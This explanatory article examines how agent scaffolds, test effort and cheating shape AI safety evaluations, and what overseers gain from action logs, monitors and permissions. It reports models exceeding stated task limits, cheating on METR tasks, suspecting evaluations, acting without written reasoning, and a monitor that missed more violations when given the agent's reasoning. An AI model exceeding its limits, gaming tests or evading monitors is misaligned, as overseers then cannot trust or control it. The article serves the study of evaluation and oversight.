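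The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in simulated cybersecurity tests. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its written reasoning and then went beyond them. It did this much less often when the instructions explicitly prohibited anything they didn't list. Plain-language limits therefore influence a model's behaviour but don't guarantee it. The readable reasoning was at least useful as evidence in these tests, since it showed that the model had understood the limit.

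METR drew some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. It credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

### What a safety test has to report

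Some governments and companies have agreed to take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy points out that these commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and it counts the test conditions as part of an evaluation. For agents, those conditions include the scaffold. Unless chance or cheating inflated it, a test score is a lower limit on what the model can do, because a better scaffold might raise it. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards at 50% on the Mac tasks. If it had tested Claude Opus 4.6 only in the simplest scaffold, where the model scored 39.2%, it would not have added them, even though the model scored 73.7% in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by even more.

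Test results also depend on how much effort the testers make. An agent that succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts looks unreliable in a single trial, but someone who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A safety evaluation should therefore report the scaffold, its tools and prompts, the limits on steps and tokens, and the number of attempts. It should also say whether the testers tried to improve the scaffold for that model. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers.

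Cheating can distort a result in the other direction. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
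| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's ability. It also believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the scaffold can change measurements of behaviour as well as ability.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions the researchers examined. If that suspicion changes how a model behaves, good conduct in an artificial test scaffold is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

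The evaluator's terms of access are also worth reporting. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What an overseer gets from the scaffold

Regardless of how a model was trained, it can act on a computer only through the software around it, and that software can log its actions. The log is valuable when the model's written reasoning is missing or misleading. In some of OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning settings, Astra carried out simulated attacks without writing any reasoning, but its actions still appeared in the log.

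Giving a monitor the agent's reasoning as well as its actions doesn't always help it catch violations. In one AISI simulation, Exame reports, a monitoring model missed 19% of the records in which Astra had committed a violation. When it also received Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, or the two models may share blind spots, since the monitor was a later version of Astra. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the cause or give the number of records compared. By contrast, a METR progress report (2026) describes an exercise in which access to working notes would have exposed a researcher playing a rogue AI almost immediately. Running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions with the reasoning would guard against both being misled by the reasoning and missing evidence in it.

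Unlike monitoring, permissions such as a block on unapproved emails don't depend on interpreting the model's behavior correctly. OpenAI combined both kinds of protection for Astra, with stricter isolation during internal use and monitoring of every external session in which the model uses tools.

Stopping points depend more on the agent's design. A scaffold with a separate planner produces a plan that a person can approve before the agent acts. If the model has learned to plan for itself, developers can still make it write a plan and wait for approval, but it may then do something different. The scaffold can prevent this by allowing only the actions in the approved plan, but then the agent has to stop whenever the plan turns out to be wrong.

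Command-line access makes it harder to choose stopping points. Claude needed about a third as many steps per Mac task in OpenClaw, so an overseer would have fewer actions to review, but each could do much more. Reading a script before it runs is easier than judging a click from its coordinates. But permission to "run commands" could cover deleting a folder as well as renaming a file, so the overseer also has to limit which files and accounts those commands can reach.
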